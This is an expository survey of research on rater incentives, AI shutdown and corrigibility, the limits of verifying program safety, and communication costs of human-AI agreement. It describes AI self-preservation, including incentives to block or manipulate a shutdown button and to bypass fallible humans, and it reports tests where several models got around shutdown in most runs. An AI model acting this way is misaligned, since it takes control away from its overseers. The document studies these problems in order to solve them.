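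Arrow's theorem survives noise better, because Mossel's lower bound on the chance of a cycle doesn't depend on the number of voters. Friedgut and colleagues used such bounds to derive their theorem for three options. They showed that if lies rarely help the voters who tell them, the choice between a and b hardly depends on where voters put c, and a rule with that property must often produce cycles unless it is nearly degenerate. So the chance that a random lie helps the voter, summed over all voters, has a fixed lower limit. With n voters, the chance for each may be only about 1/n.

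Groups are more dangerous than individuals. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) studies elections with n independent voters where every option has a reasonable chance of winning. Groups much smaller than √n are almost powerless, but groups much larger than √n can almost always elect whichever option they like. In between, their power grows smoothly with their size. In a plurality election where a million voters choose at random among three options, the gap between any two options is typically about 800 votes, so a group of 3,000 can nearly always decide the result. If one option had a five-point lead, a group would need tens of thousands of voters to overturn it.

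### Honesty in large markets

Economists have a related standard for auctions, school places and other markets. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2016) requires honesty to be approximately optimal, once the market is large enough, for participants who know at most the distribution of others' reports, not the individual reports. This must hold for every distribution in which the reports are independent and every report is possible.

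This excludes lies that help only in a rare coincidence, but not lies that help however many people take part. If all winning bidders in an auction pay the same market price, a bidder in a large auction has almost no effect on the price and little reason to lie. If they pay what they bid, everyone has a reason to bid less than the items are worth to them, even in a large auction. Azevedo and Budish found that the mechanisms with documented misreporting in large markets are the ones that fail their standard. For mechanisms in which nobody would prefer another participant's outcome, they proved that the gain from lying shrinks at a rate of almost 1/√n as the number of participants, n, grows.

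In 2013 the Wharton business school adopted a course-allocation system that meets this standard but isn't exactly strategyproof. The school told students in its training material, "You cannot influence the clearing price (you are only one of 1600 students)."

The standard is easy to meet when a developer trains one model for everybody, because no single rater among so many has much influence. But a rater without influence also has little reason to answer carefully. Paying raters can give them a reason, but it can also tempt them to misreport their preferences. If a developer pays raters for agreeing with the majority, a rater who expects most others to choose the longer answer has a reason to choose it too, and adding more raters doesn't change that.

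### When the kind of noise decides

*Smoothed Analysis of Multi-Item Auctions with Correlated Values* (Psomas, Schvartzman and Weinberg, 2018) applies smoothed analysis to the problem of selling two items to one buyer. The seller knows the distribution of the buyer's values but not the values themselves, and the buyer will lie about them if lying helps. For some distributions, the best strategyproof selling scheme has infinite expected revenue, while simple schemes, such as setting one price for both items together, earn at most 1. The original proofs rely on infinitely many possible buyers whose values are set so precisely that the slightest change would break the argument.

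Psomas and colleagues found that one natural kind of noise removes the infinite gap and another doesn't. Suppose a buyer values one item at $1,000,000 and the other at $1. If noise raises each value by up to 10% of itself, the second value rises by at most 10 cents, and an infinite gap is still possible. If noise instead raises each value by up to 10% of the buyer's larger value, the second value can rise by up to $100,000. The best scheme then earns at most about 56 times as much as a single price for both items. In general, the limit is proportional to 1/δ, where δ is the size of the noise.

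The infinite gap depends on buyers whose value for one item is many times their value for the other, and only the second kind of noise makes such buyers rare. To argue that this second kind of noise is realistic, Psomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which people would pay more for a CD when a sweater was on sale for $80 than when it cost $10.

### Dozens of raters and millions of users

Results about large electorates offer little protection to a developer with a few dozen paid raters. In the plurality example, if 15 raters rank a first and 15 rank b first, there is a 24% chance that the extra rater can gain by lying, compared with 0.1% among a million voters. The guarantees for the median method are also weak. With 30 raters and 100 features, if all the constants are 1, each rater would need to make about nine million comparisons to reduce the estimation term in the loss to 0.1.

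The (k − 1)/k theorem applies to small teams only if the developer insists on exact honesty. Lying isn't necessarily widespread in small groups, either. Azevedo and Budish cite studies of government bond auctions with a single market price, where bidders understated their values only negligibly, even with as few as 13 bidders. A developer can also check a paid rater's record. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a method by Hao and Duan that identifies the most accurate rater over time and adjusts the raters' weights to encourage honesty.

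A single liar among millions of users hardly matters, but coordinated groups do. If a million users are evenly divided, a few thousand accounts can decide the result, and one person may control them all. Checking records is also harder. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that most research on raters' incentives assumes contracted professionals, and proposes a quality signal for filtering and weighting data from unvetted users.

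Honest raters who share a bias can have the same effect as a coordinated group. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two sets of human ratings and found that raters' inconsistencies tended to skew in particular directions. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of whether content was harmful.

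## Giving an AI a reason to accept shutdown

An AI can usually achieve more of almost any goal if it stays on, so it may gain by preventing its own shutdown even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove this incentive, and these differ in how well they work despite small errors, including errors by the people who decide when to switch the AI off.

### Paying the AI to be indifferent

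In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of trouble. The AI would have a reason to seize the detonator unless it was indifferent to being destroyed. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied this idea in a small model. They wanted an AI that shuts down when its programmers press a button, neither prevents nor causes the press, builds only machines that obey the same button, and otherwise does its job. The AI gets its ordinary utility if nobody presses the button, and utility for shutting down if somebody does.

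Suppose the AI expects a utility of 10 if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the shutdown button. If the AI receives a utility of 9 for shutting down, blocking the button raises its expected utility from 9.5 to 10. If it receives 11, getting the button pressed raises its expected utility from 10.5 to 11. Only a shutdown utility of exactly 10 removes both incentives.

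Here the solution is the isolated case, and almost any error in the payment misses it. But a small error creates only a weak unwanted preference. With a payment of 9.99, blocking the button gains the AI 0.005, so it won't block the button if it must give up more than that to do so. Soares and colleagues note that a nearly exact payment may be enough when the AI must give up a lot to manipulate, but that the payment must get closer to the exact value as the AI has to give up less.

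A fixed payment also goes wrong when the AI's prospects change. Soares and colleagues therefore consider a payment that adjusts to the AI's first action, a. If $U_N$ is the ordinary utility and $U_S$ is a utility that rewards shutting down, they add to $U_S$ the correction

$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{not pressed};\,a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{pressed};\,a].$$

The AI then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. Since these are the AI's own expectations, they stay equal even if its forecast is bad, as long as it uses the same forecast to choose its actions.

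Perfect compensation causes other problems, which noise doesn't remove. Suppose the AI gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches the toss. It could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the formula sets the compensation for shutdown at 10, and the AI gets 10 either way. Building the arm gains it 5, far more than a small error could cancel. The AI also won't give up anything to make the machines it builds obey the button, because the compensation covers whatever it would lose if they didn't.

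*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses the unorthodox alternative of making shutdown the AI's main goal. Soares and colleagues had warned that an AI that wants to be shut down but can't press the button itself might do harm to make people press it.

### An AI that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an AI that wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. It has a plan worth U to the human. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait. A human who makes no mistakes allows the plan if U is positive and otherwise switches the AI off, so waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0.

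Suppose the AI's belief about U is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. On average, acting at once is worth 1 and waiting is worth 1.083, because the human stops the plan in the 16% of cases where it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfect human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better if the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative.

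Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, however much is at stake. Waiting is then worth about 1.083 − 1.167e, and bypassing the human is worth 1, so waiting is worse once e exceeds about 7%. At an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 0.967. Slightly different numbers give the same result. Noise doesn't remove this failure, because ordinary human error causes it. Errors matter less if they occur mostly in close calls, as in the Bradley–Terry model, where waiting remains better until the overall error rate reaches about 16%.

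The limit depends heavily on how uncertain the AI is. In the table, the mean stays at 1 and errors are again equally likely whatever the stakes.

| Standard deviation of the AI's belief | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.004 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1.083 | 7% |
| 2 | 1.396 | 22% |

An AI that is certain its plan is good has a reason to bypass any human who ever makes mistakes. If the AI's beliefs are accurate, bypassing an unreliable human gives that human a better result on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone. But bypassing people is dangerous if the AI is overconfident. Designers could build in extra uncertainty, but in simulations this made the AI less useful, especially when it had many options.

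Uncertainty also doesn't help if the designers gave the AI the wrong method for learning what people want. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, yet still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people.

### Which AIs resist shutdown

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks which features of an AI lead it to interfere with its shutdown button. In the basic setting, the AI can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the chance of a press. Thornley proved that an AI meeting the first six premises below will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

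| Premise | Meaning | Thornley's view of dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | A preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available | Compensation for shutdown does this, but has the faults described above |
| Backward induction | The AI takes its own next choice into account | The AI would be of little use |
| Indifference to attempted manipulation | Tampering with the button doesn't matter in itself | Trained aversion may be too narrow or too weak |
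| Indifference to shifts between equals | Moving probability between equally good prospects changes nothing | Unlikely to help |
| Transitivity | An AI that ranks A at least as high as B, and B as high as C, ranks A as high as C | Unlikely to help |
| Better chances | A higher chance of the preferred prospect is better | The AI couldn't act sensibly under uncertainty |
| Completeness | The AI prefers one of any two prospects or values them exactly equally | Worth exploring |

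Tampering doesn't matter in itself, so the three actions differ only in the chance of a press, and the AI picks the one that makes its preferred result most likely. The proof doesn't rely on a special case. Because tampering has no downside in this setting, even the slightest preference is enough to determine the AI's choice.

An AI could still avoid interfering if it had no preference about the button, but Thornley proved that such a lack of preference is rare when the premises include completeness. Suppose an AI finds between 0 and 5 facts and prefers to find more, whether its run is short or long. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the AI is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four to that short run. So each short run can tie with at most one long run, and the AI must have a preference in at least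 30 of the 36 pairs. With 100 possible numbers of facts, at most 1% of pairs can tie.

In practice, an AI would have to give something up to tamper with its shutdown button, and a weak preference about shutdown might not be enough to make it do so. Thornley replies that a more patient AI will give up more to prevent or cause a shutdown, and that patience is part of what makes an AI useful. Suppose an AI would rather find 101 facts in the second step than 50 in the first, and doesn't mind whether it shuts down at once or after a step in which it finds nothing. It will then give up the 50 facts to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from finding the 101. The theorem doesn't show that tampering is ever worthwhile, because how much the AI must give up depends on the safeguards around the button.

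Designers could train the AI to dislike tampering. Thornley objects that the AI might learn to avoid only the methods it encountered in training, such as blocking the button, and not others, such as misleading the person who would press it. The AI might also tamper despite its dislike when it has an unusually large amount to gain.

### When somebody asks the AI to stop

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts the proofs but argues that they leave out the request to shut down. A dog prefers to eat what it finds on a walk, but may drop it when told to. Similarly, a request can make an AI think its plan is more dangerous than it had believed, and an AI that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent to disobeying them.

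In the off-switch game, the AI accepts shutdown if the human's request lowers its estimate of its plan's value below zero. In the example with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, a request from a human who errs 5% of the time lowers the estimate from 1 to −0.13, so the AI accepts. If the human errs 10% of the time, the estimate falls only to 0.15, and the AI still wants to continue. Thorstad is mainly concerned with catastrophes, which make requests more persuasive. If the AI gives its plan a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of losing 50, it will accept a request from a human who errs up to about a third of the time. The argument still depends on the AI caring about the loss and taking its possibility seriously, and Thorstad's opponents doubt that developers can ensure this.

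Thorstad also discusses tests in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 AI models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) got around the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply. Clear instructions evidently make a large difference, although the tests involved no serious harm.

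### Gaps instead of ties

As a remedy, Thornley suggests dropping completeness. A person may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none if the lawyer's salary rises slightly. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from a tie, which any small improvement to either option would break. An AI with a preferential gap between short and long runs could therefore still lack a preference after small errors change the value of each, which makes gaps much more robust to such errors than exact compensation.

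Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad describes, trained agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The agents collected coins in small grids and could press a button to delay shutdown. They learned to choose a run's length almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as that length allowed.

Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. If delaying shutdown from step 2 to step 5 lets an agent collect more coins, an ordinary agent always delays it, but one of these agents does so only about half the time, even if it could collect a thousand more. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Some loss of usefulness is unavoidable, since an agent that always delays shutdown to collect more coins has the incentive that the training is meant to remove. The training also doesn't stop agents from pressing the button that delays shutdown,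 which they still do about half the time.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining such gaps with uncertainty about what people want. With non-Archimedean utilities, no gain on a less important aim can outweigh a loss on a more important one.

### Ranking deference above everything else

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) also ranks the AI's aims, but uses weights to do so. From most to least important, the aims are to wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for acting without approval. One reason for using only a few aims is a separate result by Nayebi that reaching agreement on many takes a lot of resources.

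Nayebi proved that in a single round of an extended off-switch game, the best policy for this AI is always to wait, however unreliable the human is. In the earlier example with a 10% error rate, the AI would accept the loss of 0.033 instead of bypassing the human. The AI will still carry out a harmful plan if the human mistakenly approves it. Nayebi's guarantee that people benefit on average assumes that the human always stops a plan when the available evidence suggests it is worse than shutdown.

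The gaps between the weights also limit the damage from small errors. Suppose the weights are 34, 18, 17, 12 and 1, the task is worth between −1 and 1, and any irreversible effect receives the full penalty. If the AI plans perfectly and its estimate of the total score is never wrong by more than 0.01, Nayebi's formula limits the chance of a violation to 0.8%. If the largest error is 0.1, the limit is 8%.

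The word "never" matters because the proof limits the error on every possible course of events, while Nayebi's summary refers to the mean-squared error. An estimate can be accurate on average and still badly wrong about one rare way of disabling the switch, just as the proxy reward in an earlier section was wrong about one answer in a million.

The guarantee is much weaker over several rounds. The proof requires the safety margin in one round to outweigh anything that could happen later, so the AI must discount the future steeply. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for discount factors up to 1/3. But the true limit is below 1/9, because the margin for avoiding irreversible effects can't exceed the weight on that aim, which is less than a quarter of the total weight on the four safety aims. For systems that discount the future less, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards. But if the same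 cap applies in every round, this can't work once the discount factor reaches 1/2, because all the later rounds together count for at least as much as the present one.

Even for a very impatient AI, the bound on the chance of a violation grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With a discount factor of 0.05, the bound for five rounds is about 170,000 times the bound for one. A violation in the fifth round barely lowers the AI's discounted total, so a nearly optimal policy can still include one.

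## Proving that a program is safe

The shutdown schemes in the last section protect people only if the AI's program works as designed. It would help to have a procedure that could read any program and determine, before anyone ran it, whether it was safe. A theorem Alan Turing proved in the 1930s rules out such a procedure. Noise makes some unanswerable questions about programs answerable, but often by changing the question or making the answer useless.

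### A program that does the opposite of its verdict

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. Running a program that stops will eventually show that it does, but a program still running after a year might stop the next day. Turing proved that no procedure gives the right answer in finite time for every program.

For any proposed procedure, the proof constructs a program on which the procedure fails. In the version for safety, let `check` be a procedure that is supposed to label every program "safe" or "unsafe".

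```
contrary:
    verdict = check(text of contrary)
    if verdict is "safe": perform the forbidden action
    if verdict is "unsafe": stop
```

This program performs the forbidden action if `check` labels it safe and does nothing wrong if `check` labels it unsafe, so either verdict is wrong. `check` also fails if it never gives a verdict. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same construction against any procedure for verifying AI systems. They point out that a program can obtain its own text by copying the part of memory that holds it.

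*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses the halting problem directly. It describes a program that runs another program, T, in isolation and harms people if T stops. A procedure that could always detect harmful programs could therefore determine whether T stops, which no procedure can do for every T.

Rice's theorem extends this to every property that depends only on what a program does, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. Suppose a program that does nothing counts as aligned. Given any misaligned program, we can build a new one that silently runs T and then behaves like the misaligned program. The new program is aligned exactly when T never stops, so no procedure can decide for every program whether it is aligned. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, and some of these are easy to decide. *The Unverifiability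 of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

These theorems limit checkers, not individual programs. Any one program is either safe or unsafe, so either a checker that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" is right about it. A computer that can run any program can also run a very predictable one, so *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes too far in concluding from Turing's and related theorems that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably.

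### Sound, complete and fast

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) concludes that no checker can meet three demands at once: never certify a misaligned system (soundness), never reject an aligned one (completeness), and finish in a time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the system (tractability). Agarwal also concludes that any two of these are achievable together for suitably limited systems.

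Part of the argument assumes that the checker must handle neural networks of any size. Deciding whether such a network meets even a simple condition on all its inputs is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, every sound and complete checker is slow on some networks. If the checker must also handle systems that can run arbitrary programs, Rice's theorem applies, and no checker can be sound and complete however long it runs. Agarwal acknowledges that language models with fixed context windows and finite precision fall outside Rice's theorem, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

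The other part assumes that alignment depends on behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. For any finite set of tests, an aligned system and a misaligned one could then give identical results. A fast checker can run only finitely many tests, so it must certify both systems or reject both.

This second argument works only if the checker relies on tests alone. In Agarwal's example, a system outputs 1 for every input above a threshold θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same results unless a test falls between those values. But a checker that can read the system's parameters can look at θ directly. Even without reading θ, a checker could test the input 0.05 and certify the system if the output is 1. It would then be wrong only if θ were exactly 0.05, which the slightest noise in θ would prevent. The argument is stronger for large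 networks, whose parameters nobody can interpret so easily.

### Rulebooks with certificates

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes an AI that submits programs to a gatekeeper, who has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Each verdict needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check, though the checker doesn't have to be fast. The programs may use any amount of time and memory, and the rules concern only their visible behaviour.

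| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let public output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A certificate that a program takes a forbidden action can be the number of steps after which it does so. No finite record of a program's behaviour can show that it will never take the action. A finite record also can't show that a program keeps a secret, because two outputs that agree so far may differ later, and a missing output may only be late. Pérez-Acle proves that certificates can cover a whole category of programs only if a finite record of a program's visible behaviour can show that it belongs to the category. A rule such as "publish a signed statement before acting" can meet this condition.

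For any rulebook that certifies only safe programs, Pérez-Acle builds a safe program that the rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If it did find one, the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program, so no certificate exists and the program never performs the forbidden action. In tests with four simple checkers, the program was only about 940 characters longer than the checker that failed to certify it.

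Losing this program does no harm, because it never does anything useful. A less artificial program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open question when Pérez-Acle wrote. A proof of the conjecture would certify that the program is safe.

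### Noise in the running machine

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer with finitely many internal states and a head that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. In *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, Asarin and Bouajjani (2001) let noise arbitrarily change any symbols more than n cells from the head. Only the 2n + 1 cells nearest the head are then reliable, so the machine has finitely many distinguishable configurations and a procedure can search them all. With 100 states, three symbols and n = 10, there are about a trillion configurations.

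Suppose a machine signals harm by entering a special state. If it can't reach that state even with noise, it can't reach it without noise either. One can therefore run the original machine and watch for harm, while also checking noisy versions with n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. One of these searches eventually succeeds unless the machine is harmless but could be made harmful by changes arbitrarily far from the head. Asarin and Bouajjani call all other machines robust, including every machine that always stops. Whether harm is possible is decidable for each fixed amount of noise, but they also prove that, as in the noiseless case, the limit is undecidable, so no procedure can determine for every machine whether harm remains possible however far away the noise is.

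This noise is arbitrary, so it is equivalent to noise chosen by an adversary. In *Noisy Turing Machines*, Asarin and Collins instead study random noise, which changes each symbol with a small probability ε at every step. They prove that for any fixed ε above zero, a procedure can calculate, to any accuracy, the probability that the machine ends in a given final state. If the machine can always still reach a final state, it also stops with probability 1.

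This makes some safety questions easy in an unhelpful way, because noise eventually causes some otherwise harmless programs to do harm. Suppose a program watches one memory cell forever and does harm only if the cell changes. Random noise will eventually change the cell. If the cell changes with probability 10⁻¹² per step and the computer takes a billion steps per second, this takes about 17 minutes on average. Real computers correct such errors, and so can noisy Turing machines for a time. Asarin and Collins do this by keeping three copies of the tape and taking a majority vote. These machines can solve the halting problem in the sense that their probability of answering correctly approaches 1 as the noise shrinks to zero.

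Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, study systems, such as a simple model of the weather, whose state is a point that a fixed rule moves around a bounded region of space at each step. Without noise, the long-run share of time such a system spends in different places can be impossible to compute. They prove that if each step also adds a small random displacement, these shares are computable for almost every size of noise. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019) explains that noise forces a system's possible long-run patterns to be well separated.

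Noise also limits how much information such a system can store. A number between 0 and 1 can hold infinitely many digits, but noise of about a millionth destroys those after the sixth, leaving roughly 20 bits. Braverman and colleagues conjecture that in systems with finitely many dimensions, noise always removes uncomputable behaviour. They name a computer with unlimited storage as an exception, because it can keep adding reliable memory cells. Their result therefore doesn't make arbitrary programs checkable. It also concerns how often something happens in the long run, not whether it ever happens.

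Undecidability can survive small errors in physical systems too. Henzinger and Raskin (2000), in *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems*, study machines that combine discrete steps with continuous quantities, such as clocks. Earlier proofs that questions about these machines are undecidable encoded a computation in one exactly timed sequence of events, so any change in the timing ruined the encoding. Henzinger and Raskin encoded the computation in a "tube" of sequences with slightly different timings. The questions remained undecidable, although many researchers had hoped that ignoring exact coincidences of timing would make them decidable.

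Their tubes can be as narrow as necessary, as long as each has some width. With a fixed limit on precision, many of these questions become decidable. Each bad case here has other bad cases around it, but any fixed amount of noise, however small, removes some of them.

### Choosing the program at random

Noise in a running machine doesn't change which program it was given, but a program chosen at random may still be unlikely to be a hard one. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, proved that for one standard kind of Turing machine, a fast procedure solves the halting problem for almost all programs, with the share approaching 100% as the number of states grows.

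The procedure works because most programs in this model soon move the head off the tape, which ends the computation. The tape has a left end, where the head starts, and half of all programs move off it on their first step. Most others move left and right like a random walk until they fall off too, usually before returning to an earlier state. The procedure only has to run a program for as many steps as the program has states and check whether the head has fallen off. This doesn't work if the tape is endless in both directions. Hamkins and Miasnikov find this dependence on the model unsatisfactory, and compare their result to counting C++ programs with syntax errors, which would make almost every program trivial.

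Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, avoid such accidents by considering "optimal" programming languages, in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. They prove that for these languages every procedure fails on a share of programs that may be tiny but doesn't shrink to zero as programs get longer. The number of halting programs with up to n bits takes about n bits to specify. A procedure that failed on only a fraction 2^(−d) of programs up to that length would give an estimate of this number that could be corrected with only about n − d more bits, so d can't keep growing.

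Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which only 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but running each for 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical". These figures exclude programs that the experiment couldn't classify as safe or unsafe, which may include the hardest ones. People and training processes also don't choose instructions at random.

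Small random changes to a program's text are closer to smoothed analysis, but an adversary can easily protect a hard program from them by adding a long comment, which the computer ignores. If the program has 1,000 characters and the comment has 999,000, changing one character at random leaves the program's behaviour the same at least 99.9% of the time.

The theorem also applies to checkers that toss coins. If such a checker were right at least two-thirds of the time on every program, one could work through the possible coin tosses and take the majority verdict, which would always be right and involve no randomness. The theorem rules this out.

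### Running only programs that can be checked

Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems only from components that are proven safe, combined in ways that preserve safety, rather than running arbitrary programs. They also want every system to stop after a limited time. A filter can then check each finished output and replace any bad one with a safe default. This filter only works with a reliable test of whether an output is acceptable, which they assume is available. They warn that a language model run in a loop, as in AI agents, is no longer guaranteed to stop unless something limits the number of rounds.

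Melo and colleagues go too far in suggesting that guaranteed stopping is enough to make alignment decidable. Consider a program that receives a number n, runs another program T for n steps, and does harm if T has stopped by then. The first program always stops, but it is safe for every n only if T never stops. Their method of checking every input works because they also fix the length of the inputs. The filter avoids this problem by checking outputs one at a time.

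Alfonseca and colleagues object that restricting the programs can't work for a superintelligence, because it would need a language that can express any computation in order to help with problems such as epidemics and climate change. But a system can use such a language without accepting every program written in it. Linux, for example, has a checker that admits small extension programs only if it can prove them safe. This approach depends on whether enough useful programs have such proofs, which the undecidability theorems don't settle.

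A checker can remain sound by giving up completeness and returning "unsure" for some programs. `contrary` is then no longer a problem if "unsure" means that the program doesn't run. Pérez-Acle's methods certified 98.2% of all valid programs of one to four instructions as safe or unsafe, with no mistakes. Larger systems are harder to certify. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to give outputs of at least 0.5 throughout a square region, but a sound checker could certify only a box covering 49% of the region. Splitting the region into smaller boxes would probably certify more of it, but this takes longer and quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows.

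Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a procedure can decide every question about their behaviour. But a program that takes 1,000 bits of input has about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs to check. Limiting the check to a program's first T steps helps only if T is small. Pérez-Acle proves, under standard assumptions about efficient simulation, that a checker that is always right about what programs do within T steps must take time roughly proportional to T on some programs. If it answered much sooner, a version of `contrary` would have time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted. Similarly, a checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory needs at least about m bits itself.

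## Overseeing with limited communication and computing power

The checkers in the last section could use only a program's text or behaviour. An overseer can also exchange messages with an AI, or have two AIs argue in front of a judge. The main limits are then how much people can read and how much anyone can compute, rather than undecidability.

### Alignment as agreement

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some AI, about M objectives, such as honesty and privacy. Each objective assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible state of a task. No agent knows the true state, but each has a prior (a probability for every state before the conversation starts) and some private information, and uses these to estimate each objective's value. The agents announce their estimates in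 turn and update them. They succeed if, for every objective and every two agents, the final estimates differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

This is a best case, because the agents are honest and start out as perfect reasoners. Nayebi argues that if agreement takes a lot of communication or computing power even here, it will take at least as much in practice. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since agents can share a mistake.

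### How many bits agreement takes

Nayebi's main lower bound is that, for some objectives and priors, every method of communicating needs on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, proves this by giving each agent a private number and making the objective depend on the sum of these numbers.

Suppose a person knows x, an AI knows y, and the objective is (x + y)/2. Both numbers are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the two agents want to agree to within 0.01 with probability 90%. For any one sequence of messages and any value of y, at most 4% of the possible values of x lead to agreement. Since t bits allow at most 2^t sequences, the chance of agreement is at most 0.04 × 2^t. The agents therefore need at least 5 bits, and each tenfold gain in precision requires about 3.3 more.

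Small noise doesn't reduce the communication required, because the example doesn't depend on finely tuned numbers. The proof uses a specially chosen objective and priors, but typical values of x and y then require it. The bound is also very low, at about 5,000 bits for a thousand separate objectives, or roughly a paragraph of text. Communication becomes impractical only if the number of objectives, M, is astronomically large, for instance if every possible state needs its own objective. Objectives can also share information, so if the same ten facts settle a thousand objectives, the agents need to discuss only those ten facts.

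The factor of N² is doubtful. The proof adds up the bits that each pair of agents needs, which assumes that no bit helps more than one pair. But the agents could all send their numbers to one agent, who adds them up and sends back the total. With 1,000 agents and the same precision, this takes about 34,000 bits, whereas adding up the pairs gives more than two million. Other objectives might still need N² bits.

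### Agents with different priors

Nayebi also describes a procedure that always reaches agreement, after a number of messages of order

$$MN^2D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2},$$

where D is the number of possible states.

The second term builds on a 2005 result by Scott Aaronson. Two agents who share a prior need only about 1/(δε²) messages to agree within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, however many states there are. Because they share a prior, neither can predict which way new information will move an estimate, so the estimate follows a random walk. As long as they disagree by more than ε with probability δ, each message adds about δε² to the walk's average squared distance from its start. That average can't exceed 1, because the estimate stays between 0 and 1.

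The first term comes from finding a shared prior. Whenever an announcement surprises a listener, the listener can rule out some states. After at most about ND such surprises, a single prior fits everything the agents now believe. They find it with a linear program and adopt it. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million states and 300 give about 10⁹⁰, so this stage is infeasible for open-ended tasks.

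Another lower bound, of order MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the priors start, suggests that the dependence on D is unavoidable. But this bound covers only agents who construct an exactly shared prior by one particular method and who never let one bit change the relative odds of two states by more than a fixed factor.

Agents can approximately agree without having exactly the same prior. If their priors differ by a total of ν across all states, their estimates from the same information differ by at most 2ν on average. With ν = 0.001, the estimates differ by more than 0.05 at most 4% of the time, so the agents can skip the first stage and talk as if they shared a prior. Nayebi suggests that human and AI priors may be close on average if the AI learns mostly from human data. The number of states is therefore a serious obstacle for agents with very different beliefs, but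 it may not be for agents with similar ones.

### Rare states and finite samples

Real agents can't update perfectly, so Nayebi also studies agents who estimate one another's beliefs from random samples. The proven limit on their running time is exponential in D. Even for two agents who share a prior and only need to agree to within 1/2 with probability 1/2, the limit is about 10^(10^13) steps.

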